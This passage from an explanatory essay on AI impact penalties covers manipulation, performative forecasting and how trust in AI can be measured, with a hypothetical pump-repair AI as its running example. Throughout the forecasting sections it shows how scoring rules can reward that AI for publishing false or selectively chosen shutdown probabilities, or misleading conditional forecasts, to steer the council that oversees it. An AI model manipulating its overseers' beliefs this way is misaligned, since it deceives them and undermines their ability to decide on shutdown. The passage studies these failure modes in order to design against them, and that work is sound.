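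Article 5 of the same Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A boast that led the council to buy a system that worked well would probably not qualify. The threshold keeps minor cases, such as flattering photographs, outside the ban. It is less useful to the designer of an impact penalty because it depends on a definition of harm.

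### Can a penalty recognise manipulation without human values?

Impact penalties are attractive partly because designers don't have to write down what people value. A penalty on manipulation appears to lose that advantage.

This problem is more serious for some parts of the penalty than for others. An AI could check whether the log matches the station's sensors without knowing what anyone wants, because that is a question of fact. Deciding which omissions matter, or whether a photograph is unfair, requires a view of what the council ought to base its decision on, which the mathematics doesn't supply. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case also fit other stories, and that in some of them the influence seems desirable. For example, the AI might be encouraging Bob to do physiotherapy, which he dreads at first and later values, and the ratings could still be −100 and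 then +100.

On AXRP, Krakovna doubted that a measure could be useful without any information about human preferences, echoing a point by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, a robot crossing a room knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters if the water was special in some way but not if it was ordinary, and a measure can't reflect that difference without some information about people's preferences. Krakovna wasn't sure how good this example was. Beliefs about the AI raise the same problem. Two reports might each raise the council's confidence in the AI from 50% to 80%, one by explaining the AI's record and the other by frightening councillors about the alternative. A measure of how far confidence moved would be the same for both.

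Krakovna didn't think this mattered much. Designers can put information about preferences into an impact measure through the features of the world it tracks or the weight it gives to different options. One objection is that if the AI has to learn human preferences anyway, it might as well learn all of them and do without the measure. Krakovna was uncertain here, but suggested that a separate term for low impact might make the AI's objective easier for people to interpret. That seems right for deception in particular. A council that sees a 20-point penalty for a false log entry knows what to investigate, but it wouldn't if the penalty were included only in an overall score.

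Commenters on Arbital's article about low impact argued about whether an AI should learn which changes matter or have them specified. One proposed that the AI should avoid any change that it predicts a human would call problematic if asked. Designers would then only have to give the AI enough information to predict people's judgements. If it predicted badly, it would be unsure about many changes and could treat them all with caution.

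The commenter also argued that learning should do at least as well as a hand-written measure. Suppose that 1% of big changes are important. An AI that can learn which changes are big, but not which are important, can still assign each big change a 1% chance of being important. It then has at least as much information as a measure of size would give it, and it may learn more. The commenter added that learning had a better track record than working things out by hand, and doubted that low impact would ever have a clean theoretical definition.

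The replies seem to be by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who created the article, since one of them mentions editing it. They describe a practical problem with checking. Ten people who each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day can look at 440 items. If the AI ranks a catastrophic action as the thousandth most worrying, nobody will see it. The commenter expected that only a few obvious things would need checking, but according to the reply, any procedure strict enough to catch disasters would also raise a huge number of false alarms.

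Another question in the replies is whether a learned concept would keep working as the AI's options expanded. Image classifiers can fail on certain patterns of static, and an AI trained to flag dangerous changes might have learned a peculiar rule that fails in a similar way. If designers understood what low impact was, they could check which rule the AI had learned. The commenter was thinking of a related risk, in which a weak agent with poor plans is followed by a smarter one whose plans are partly designed to look low-impact. The two sides disagreed about how likely a learned predictor was to keep working.

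In another Arbital thread, Yudkowsky (2016) responded to the suggestion that this was simply an empirical question. He worried that nobody could settle it before it mattered. A simple system might seem to learn a concept perfectly because the test problems resembled the training problems, so its success would not show what a far more capable system would do. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

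For manipulation, prediction has an advantage that the commenter didn't mention. It could cover both the selected truths and the photograph without a definition that fits both, because the AI would only have to predict whether the councillors would object if they knew how it had put the report together. But the designer must specify whether the AI predicts their judgment from before or after the campaign. After a successful campaign they may say they don't mind, just as Bob the conspiracy theorist approved of what had happened to him. An AI that predicts this later judgment can make it more favourable by making the campaign more persuasive. Predicting the judgment they would have given beforehand, with the full log in front of them, removes that incentive, but the AI will then keep working to their old opinion even if they change their minds for good reasons.

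Yudkowsky's worry about testing also applies to this version. The town could collect a thousand reports, have councillors mark each one as fair or misleading, and train the AI until it predicted their marks on reports it hadn't seen. But all of these reports would be of a kind that councillors already knew how to judge. A more capable AI might find a new way of selecting truths, one that no councillor had come across, and its score on the thousand reports would be poor evidence of what it would predict about reports written that way.

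## Can an AI predict how people will react to it?

To count the belief-mediated effects of the open repair, the AI has to forecast what other towns will do when they hear about it. If it keeps the forecast to itself, this is ordinary forecasting, although it may be very hard. The problem changes once people know the forecast. A careful council would probably ask for an estimate of the effects before approving a repair, and councillors would then react to the estimate as well as the repair. Even without an estimate, residents who know that the AI refuses jobs when it expects an uproar can take a refusal as a sign that it expects one.

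### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. In his best-known example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is failing and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers onto another road. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that, for this reason, accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, as Perdomo recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

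Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election polls that year. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have reacted to it. A correct public forecast, P*, is a fixed point:

P* = R(P*)

For a single probability, such a value exists if the true probability changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1. The true probability can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of many quantities at once, provided that the quantities stay within limits and R is continuous.

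R can jump when someone acts only if a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose the pump AI publishes the probability that the council will switch it off. If the figure is 50% or more, the station manager fixes the AI's faults and the council keeps it. If the figure is lower, the manager does nothing and the council switches it off, so no single figure is correct. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions a real example from Wisconsin, where schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff.

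Even if a correct forecast exists, it may be impossible to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know R completely, including how far people will believe the forecast. If they only half believe it, the fixed point is at a different value. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

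Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, it can come true even if the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome privately. Residents deciding whether to trust a new AI may be closer to trackers, since they have little evidence except their neighbours' opinions.

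The philosopher Ian Hacking studied a slower process he called a looping effect. When experts classify people, those people may change how they see themselves and how they behave, until the classification no longer fits. Suppose the AI sorts residents into those who accept automation and those who resist it, and the local paper prints the labels. Some of the resisters might start a campaign because of the label. The AI would then need a new R, because the old one described residents who had not yet read the labels.

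### The council example

Suppose that R is smooth and the AI knows it exactly. The AI publishes a probability p that the council will switch it off this year. A higher figure makes councillors more nervous, so the true probability becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

The only fixed point is 0.4. If the AI publishes 40%, the true probability is 40%.

To get honest forecasts, people often use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what they believe. A common one is the Brier loss, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower loss is better. Proper scoring rules normally assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Here it does, and the expected loss is

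(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The squared difference is the forecast's error. The rest is the uncertainty that would remain even if the AI reported the exact probability.

| Published forecast | True probability | Error | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

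With these numbers, the expected loss simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so the AI minimizes it by reporting 0. That forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it makes the council's decision easier to predict. It also halves the AI's chance of being switched off compared with the honest forecast, although survival isn't part of the AI's objective.

The incentive can also make the AI's shutdown more likely. If the true probability of shutdown were 0.4 + 0.5p, the fixed point would be 0.8 and the expected loss would be 0.4 − 0.3p. The AI would then report 1 and raise its chance of being switched off from 80% to 90%. In both cases, the AI gets a better score by making the outcome more certain.

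Changing to another proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule has reaction curves for which the only fixed point is not the best report, even if people's reactions are mild. If the curves vary randomly in a reasonably smooth way, a fixed point strictly between the extremes is almost never the best report.

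But the error is smaller when people react less. Under the Brier loss, the best report differs from the true probability by at most the slope of the curve times the report's distance from 50%. In the council example, that limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual difference is 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear reactions. On average, the best report was 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

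With only two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as they like if they know how steep the curve could be. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with exponential scoring rules. One such rule, where a higher score is better, is

S(p, y) = e^(50p) × (1/50 + y − p)

Under this rule, the AI in the council example scores best by reporting 0.42, and the true probability is then 0.41. But the rule penalizes a small error about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one half, so an AI trained this way might be very careless about forecasts near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance. If the council has a third option, such as restricting the AI to night shifts, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reactions of a given strength.

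*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation when there are two outcomes. It constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

Another solution is to score only the error and ignore the remaining uncertainty. The fixed point then has a loss of 0, and the AI has no reason to prefer a more predictable council. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows how to estimate this error without knowing the true probability. But the estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and one council's decision about one AI provides only one. The designer would need similar councils that had received the same forecast.

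### Learning from people's reactions

In practice, the AI will have to learn f from data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of learning when predictions affect the data. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people respond to that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a piece of data z. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when every model is judged on the data it would itself produce:

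θ_opt minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it has produced:

θ_stable minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

In the council example, 0 is optimal and 0.4 is stable. If the AI published 0 in a hundred similar towns, about 20 councils would switch it off, and anyone who saw the results would change the forecast to 0.2. If it published 0.4, about 40 would switch it off, and nobody would have a reason to change the forecast. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither optimality nor stability implies the other in general.

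The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. Starting from a forecast of 0, retraining on each new set of results gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on, halving the distance to 0.4 each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For the Brier loss, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be less than 1, and the council's ε is 0.5. In the threshold example, where the manager steps in at 50%, no value of ε is large enough to describe the jump, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

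If the condition holds, retraining lets the AI reach an honest forecast without rewarding it for moving the council, because each round takes the latest results as given and fits the forecast to them. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models are close together when reactions are weak. In the council example, the gap between them is 0.4, which is within the paper's limit of 0.5.

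*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) examines stronger reactions. It writes ρ for εβ/γ, so retraining converges when ρ is below 1. The paper proves that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists don't expect an efficient method for that. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and linear reactions, but it concerns models with many parameters. For a single probability with a smooth reaction curve, an AI can still find the fixed point easily by repeatedly halving the range that must contain it. The difficulty matters more for an AI that publishes forecasts of thousands of linked reactions, as it might if it had to disclose its estimates for all of Armstrong and Levinstein's variables.

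Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by choosing at random among several models. They start with a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Picking at random from all the models the learner has used gives a mixture that is approximately stable, however people react. In the threshold example, the AI could publish a figure just under 50% half the time and exactly 50% the other half. Half of the councils would switch it off, so the forecasts would be right on average.

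This is of limited help to the designer of an impact penalty. The council reads only one figure, and in the threshold example that figure is always badly wrong. The learner also finds out how people react by publishing forecasts and watching, so by the time it has learned the effects, it has already caused many of them. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number of trials to roughly the number of the model's parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A large model would still need many trials.

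Perdomo raises another problem with forecasts that are right on average. Suppose the true probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates between 50% and slightly more is right on average, but has an expected Brier loss of about 0.25, which is about the worst possible. Forecasting 0% would make the true probability 1% and the loss only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. Steering makes sense for a hospital that predicts heart disease in order to prevent it, but a designer would worry about an AI that did the same when forecasting its own shutdown.

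All of this also depends on people reacting consistently. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model would produce the same data if used again later, and Hacking's looping effects break that assumption. Farina and Perdomo extend the earlier result to cases where the data depend on every model used so far, so changing reactions don't rule out stability. But the AI can't assume that a forecast that was correct last year would be correct if published again.

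### When several forecasts would be honest

If people react strongly enough, more than one forecast can come true. Suppose that when the forecast is high, the town's departments stop relying on the AI, which makes it easy for the council to switch it off. When the forecast is low, they build their work around the AI and the council would find it hard to do without. The true probability might then follow a curve that Oesterheld and colleagues use for a bank run:

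f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

| Published forecast | True probability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. An AI that had to be honest could still decide whether the council would probably keep it or probably switch it off. (If the slope of the curve is less than 1 everywhere, there is only one fixed point. Here the slope is about 1.2 at 60%.)

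Scoring rules favor some fixed points over others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a strictly proper rule never ranks a fixed point highest if it lies between two others, so 60% always scores worse than at least one of the other honest forecasts, 10% and 90%. Under the Brier loss, 10% and 90% score equally well, but the AI would do better than either by dishonestly reporting 100%, which would make the true probability about 95%. In the bank version, the Brier loss would reward a newspaper's AI for announcing that a run was certain and so making one very likely.

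With repeated retraining, the final forecast depends on an arbitrary starting point. A first forecast of 59% falls to 10%, while one of 61% rises to 90%. The AI has no reason to prefer either result, but whoever sets the starting forecast influences the council's decision, possibly without knowing it.

### What each position has to predict

The four positions lead to different forecasts even with the simpler curve, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Suppose the council would switch the AI off with 30% probability if the AI published nothing. The AI now has to publish a forecast, and its task score is the Brier loss.

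| How the designer treats reactions | What the AI publishes | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out of the penalty | 0% | 20% |
| Counts every change | 20% | 30% |
| Holds beliefs fixed in the score | 30% | 35% |
| Penalises false statements | 40% | 40% |

If the penalty leaves out reactions, the AI doesn't need to predict them to calculate its impact. But predicting them still helps the AI if they affect its task score, and here they lead it to report 0%. Armstrong's method of comparing worlds with the same message wouldn't prevent this, because the council reads 0% in both worlds.

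An AI that counts every change has to know the reaction curve, but it doesn't need the fixed point. If the penalty is large enough, it publishes a false forecast of 20%, because the council then behaves as it would have without a forecast, so publishing has no measured effect. (If the penalty is μ times the change in the true probability, any μ above 0.2 is enough.) If publishing were optional, the AI could get the same result by saying nothing. So the penalty that rewarded a secret repair would also reward a misleading estimate of how people will react.

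Counting every change is less of a problem when the forecast is unpublished, because nobody reacts to it. The AI doesn't have to find a forecast that stays correct after publication. It can predict how people would respond to each possible repair and add up the effects. It still needs a good model of people, and that model will be least reliable for reactions to things people have never seen.

Holding beliefs fixed removes the circularity. The AI treats the chance of a shutdown as 30% whatever it publishes, so it does best by publishing 30%. A counterfactual oracle would give the same answer, but once the council has read the forecast, the true chance is 35%.

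Oesterheld and colleagues suggest another method, which does lead to an honest public forecast. The AI holds the current true probability fixed while it chooses its forecast, then updates that probability to reflect people's reaction, and repeats. As with retraining, it ends up at 40% without being rewarded for moving the council. With the steeper curve, somebody would still have to choose the starting point or a rule for selecting a fixed point, such as Bengio and colleagues' rule of choosing the one with the least predicted harm.

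Of the positions, penalising false statements depends most on the fixed point, because 40% is the only figure that remains true once the council has read it. With the steeper curve, 10%, 60% and 90% would all be true once published, so an AI that wanted to stay on could publish 10%. This resembles the selective report on ten successful repairs. The designer could require the AI to publish all three figures, or a range as Heitzig proposes, and to explain that the outcome depends partly on what the council believes.

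In the threshold example, any figure the AI publishes is false, so a penalty on false forecasts would punish it whatever figure it published. Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting the outcome separately for each possible reaction. The AI can then correctly report that the council will keep it if the manager fixes its faults and will switch it off if not. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the manager's decision. If the forecast also made councillors nervous, the AI would have to include their reaction among the conditions.

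An AI scored on conditional forecasts can still improve its expected score by lying. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that fits a council choosing between two ways of repairing the pump. One repair has a 50% chance of lasting ten years and the other has 25%, and the council will choose whichever the AI rates higher. If the AI reports both correctly, the council chooses the better repair and the AI's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the better repair and 25% for the worse one, the council chooses the worse one and the AI's expected loss falls to about 0.19. The 25% forecast is accurate, and the false forecast is never tested because the council didn't choose that repair.

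To fix this, Boeken and colleagues base most of the AI's score on how well things turn out for the council and a smaller part on accuracy. The AI then scores higher by steering the council towards the better repair. But the designer has to specify what counts as a good outcome for the council, and has to know the smallest difference in value between the options to keep the accuracy part from outweighing that difference.

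## Can changes in belief about an AI be measured?

The figure of 30 used so far for the open repair's belief-mediated effects is invented. A designer with a real pump would have to estimate it by finding out how much the repair changed people's beliefs about the AI, and then how much of the repair's total effect came through that change. These can differ a lot, since residents may come to think much better of the AI and do nothing about it, while a council whose opinion rises only slightly may buy a system.

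### Separating the effect of belief from the rest

*Causal mediation analysis* is a statistical method for dividing an effect between the routes it takes. Let T be 1 if the AI makes the open repair and 0 if it stands idle. M(t) is the opinion of the AI that a neighbouring council would hold in each case. Y(t, m) is what the council would do given T = t and opinion m, for example 1 if it buys a similar system and 0 if it doesn't. Then

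total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

effect through belief = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The difference between the two is the natural direct effect, which a path-specific objective keeps. Y(1, M(0)) is hard to measure because nobody can observe a council that has a mended pump nearby but still holds the opinion it would have formed of the AI if the AI had done nothing.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that researchers can use data to identify the average effect a treatment has on behaviour by changing belief, under an assumption called sequential ignorability. Roughly, after adjusting for the recorded factors, no hidden factor may influence any two of the treatment, the belief and the behaviour. *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2024) points out that the researcher must also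 be able to measure the belief.

Randomly choosing which districts get a repair rules out hidden causes of the treatment. It doesn't rule out hidden causes of both belief and behaviour, and *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) notes that no experiment can enforce the part of the assumption that excludes them, even by randomising. If researchers could randomly assign opinions to councils, they would learn what councils do at a given opinion, but not which opinion each council would have formed if the AI had done nothing.

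A made-up case shows how large the error can be. By lottery, 100 towns are near an open repair and 100 are not, and half of each group is short of mechanics. Towns with a shortage are readier to trust the AI and also readier to buy one. The repair makes every town 20 percentage points more likely to buy, but only because it uses up the region's spare parts. Trust has no effect on purchases at all. Among the towns near the repair, the purchases look like this:

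| | Towns that trust the AI | Towns that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Short of mechanics | 24 of 40 bought | 6 of 10 bought |
| Not short of mechanics | 2 of 10 bought | 8 of 40 bought |
| All | 26 of 50 (52%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

A researcher who doesn't know about the shortage sees that towns that trust the AI are 24 points more likely to buy. Suppose 50% of towns near the repair trust the AI, compared with 10% elsewhere. The standard calculation multiplies the 24 points by the 40-point rise in trust and attributes 9.6 of the 20 points to belief, when the true figure is 0. Recording the shortage corrects the error here, because trust makes no difference within either of the first two rows.

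Other shared causes are harder to deal with because the treatment produces them. *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (2019) applies mediation analysis to randomised tests of online services. It describes sequential ignorability as unverifiable and lists such causes among the usual reasons it fails. At the pumping station, steady water pressure after the repair may improve the council's opinion of the AI and also save money that the council can spend on a second system. If the researcher ignores the pressure, its effect on spending looks like an effect of belief. But holding the pressure fixed removes part of the repair's effect on belief.

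Imai and colleagues accept that the assumption may be too strong in many applications, and recommend a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the estimate changes if a hidden cause exists. In the example, the researcher could report that belief accounts for 9.6 points if no hidden cause explains the gap between trusting and distrusting towns, 4.8 if one explains half of it, and 0 if one explains all of it. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single number, but somebody still has to judge how strong a hidden cause could plausibly be.

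An experiment by Schilke and Reimann in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse whose managing director has sent a colleague a dismissal notice. Half learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. Participants also rated how typical, committed and authentic the director seemed. In separate analyses, the disclosure's effect on trust was −0.37 through typicality, −0.52 through authenticity and −0.63 through commitment. These add up to −1.52, but the total effect was −0.43, so they can't be separate shares of it. Schilke and Reimann argue that the effect runs through typicality first and then through the other two, and their data fit that order. But they randomised only the disclosure,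 and someone who takes a dislike to the director may give low ratings on everything, including trust.

Researchers may also measure the wrong belief. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model going through training, and AI persuaded them less afterwards. The exercise raised their AI literacy scores but barely changed their trust in AI, and neither score predicted how far the AI persuaded them. The questionnaires therefore did not measure whatever made them harder to persuade.

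### Asking people tells them that the AI exists

Researchers can usually find out what residents think of the AI only by asking them. A resident who has never heard of it learns from the question "How far do you trust the AI that repairs the pump?" that the AI exists and repairs the pump. The survey then produces its own existence effect. This is an *observer effect*, a change in people's behaviour or beliefs caused by being watched, studied or questioned.

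The best-known example is the Hawthorne effect, named after a telephone factory near Chicago where researchers ran productivity experiments between 1924 and 1933. According to the popular account, output rose whatever the researchers changed. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, note that the last two experiments don't fit this account. They also cite Levitt and List's 2011 reanalysis of the lighting experiments, which found only weak evidence that workers responded more to experimental changes in light than to natural ones.

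Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether being studied changes people's behaviour, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure the effect, of which 12 provided some statistically significant evidence for it. The pooled odds ratio was 1.17, which means that if 50% of people would do something when not being studied, about 54% would do it when being studied. In the five randomised trials that could be pooled, the ratio was only 1.06, and the data were compatible with no effect. Berkhout and colleagues reviewed later studies in primary care and found a ratio of 1.41 overall, but 1.04 in the eight studies with better evidence. Results varied widely in both reviews, and McCambridge and colleagues doubt that there is a single Hawthorne effect.

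So being studied probably doesn't change behaviour much in a well-run trial of a familiar activity. The effect could be different with an unfamiliar AI. Almost all of these studies concerned health, and the reviews measured behaviour, not opinions. McCambridge and colleagues suggest that effects on thoughts and feelings might be larger, and that a question can cause change by raising something a person had never considered. For many residents, who repairs their pump will be such a question.

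The psychologist Richard Solomon devised a way to measure the effect of asking. Researchers divide people at random into four groups and measure the outcome in all of them at the end:

| Group | Asked beforehand | Receives the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | No |
| D | No | No |

If each letter stands for its group's average outcome, C − D is the effect of asking alone, and B − D is the effect of the treatment on people nobody had asked. A conventional trial that questions everyone beforehand has only groups A and C, so its result is A − C. The difference between A − C and B − D shows whether asking changed how people responded to the treatment.

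*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of home visits that encouraged Cherokee women to attend cervical screening. Among women whom researchers had interviewed first, 71% of those who received visits reported attending, against 65% of those who didn't. Among women with no interview, the figures were 76% and 63%. The interview may therefore have halved the apparent benefit, from 13 points to 6, although the test for this was not statistically significant. In a Norwegian study of sex education, the apparent benefit was instead greater among students who had completed a questionnaire first. After six months, training appeared to raise condom use by 19 points in that group and to lower it by 9 points among the other students, though this contrast had weakened by 12 months. The review found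 only ten eligible studies and concluded that they couldn't show whether research assessments commonly cause such bias.

Researchers have also applied Solomon's design to beliefs. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* tests a message about what medical scientists think of cannabis for chronic pain, and begins by checking whether questions asked before the message changed its effect. Experiments on AI often omit this check. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), every participant stated their trust in AI before the researchers randomised who would see a warning about AI persuasion. The warning might affect people differently if they hadn't just been asked whether they trust AI.

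The four-group design can't fully solve the problem for existence effects, because group D still has to answer a survey at the end. A resident who first hears of the AI from that survey can give an opinion of it that they didn't hold before. The design works better with outcomes that the town records anyway, such as calls to the old contractor or attendance at council meetings.

### Experiments that vary what people hear

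Researchers can isolate a belief about an AI by varying what they tell people about it separately from what it does. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind. In it, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Of the 348 people who played against a bot, 188 knew it was a bot and 160 believed it was human. Of the 350 who played against a human, 170 knew this and 180 believed they were playing a bot.

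People cooperated in 46% of decisions when the partner was really a bot and 41% when it was really a human. But believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled the bot's advantage. Being told that the partner was a bot made no significant difference in the first round. In the next two rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot even if it had behaved the same way as a supposed human. Telling 190 people that they would probably do better by treating the bot like a human changed almost nothing.

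Even here, the ten points come partly from changes in the bot's behavior. The bot adjusted its strategy to the payoffs it received, and it lowered its expectations further when people knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. So in later rounds people were reacting both to the label and to a bot that the label had indirectly made less cooperative. The same could happen at the pumping station if residents who distrust the AI stop reporting leaks and its repairs get worse.

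Separating the effect of the label from the effect of the partner required lying to about half of the participants. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants who had an adviser knew whether it was an AI or a person. The 572 people in the final sample had a chance to win £97 and were asked how much they would donate to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed what they did with the money. Because everyone who got the AI's advice knew it came from an AI, the study can't show whether they preferred what it wrote or the idea of getting advice from an AI.

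Researchers can also avoid lying by keeping the work the same and varying only whether people learn that AI was involved. Schilke and Reimann did this in 13 earlier experiments, reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). The experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Trust fell by 16% among students whose professor admitted using AI for grading, by 18% among investors whose firm disclosed it in advertisements, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers. It fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI, which supports the assumption that a secret repair, if discovered, would cause a bigger reaction than an open one. But these experiments measured trust in people who use AI, and the council's trust in the AI itself might change differently.

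More recent experiments have separated the effect of telling people that they are talking to an AI from the effect of telling them what it is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a July 2026 test with 1,500 people in the UK, run just before the EU's duty to disclose AI took effect. Participants talked with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. One group saw no notice, one learned that it was talking to an AI, and one learned that the chatbot intended to persuade. The plain AI notice made no meaningful difference to persuasion. The researchers had decided in advance to treat an effect of up to 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, and the estimate and its margin of error fell within that range. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion.

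A change in what people believe about an AI doesn't reliably indicate a change in what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning some of them about this changed their opinion of the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they intended to make amends. By contrast, the role-playing exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM* reduced persuasion without changing trust. Both changed in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, where people who had the AI's manipulative tactics pointed out to them rated its intentions at 3.51, against 5.02 in the control group, and the AI shifted their beliefs less.

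Both groups in that experiment also trusted AI in general less by the end. A survey that covered only opinions of the chatbot itself would have missed this. Residents who catch the pump AI in a lie may likewise become suspicious of an unrelated system at the hospital.

Stated trust can also be a poor measure of belief because people act on doubts they don't report. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* found that among 40 readers of news articles, stated trust fell only when a notice described the use of AI in detail. But readers checked sources more often after any notice, even one that was a single line long.

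The size of the reaction depends heavily on the setting. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites an early sales experiment by Luo and colleagues in which telling customers about the AI cut purchase rates by more than 79%. The plain notice in the UK study barely changed persuasion. Wording may also matter. *How to Disclose?* (2026) randomises features such as explicitness and emotional tone in notices about AI in crowdfunding campaigns, keeping the rest of the text as similar as possible. The designer of the pump AI would need to test the actual notice on people like the town's residents, because a figure from another study could be far off.

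### Measuring the change in behaviour directly

If it is too hard to measure belief, the designer can measure how much people's behaviour changes by any route. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this for digital platforms. It builds on the theory of performative prediction. A firm's performative power is

P = max over f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

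Here z(u) describes what person u does now, z_f(u) describes what the same person would do if the firm took action f, and dist measures the distance between them. P is the largest average change that the firm could cause with any available action. Nobody can try every action, but the effect of any single one is a lower bound on P.

The distance counts changes in both directions. Suppose a log entry leads 10 councils out of 100 to buy a system and deters another 10 that would have bought one. The number of purchases stays the same, but 20% of councils have changed what they do. An impact penalty should count those changes, so a comparison of total purchases could badly underestimate R.

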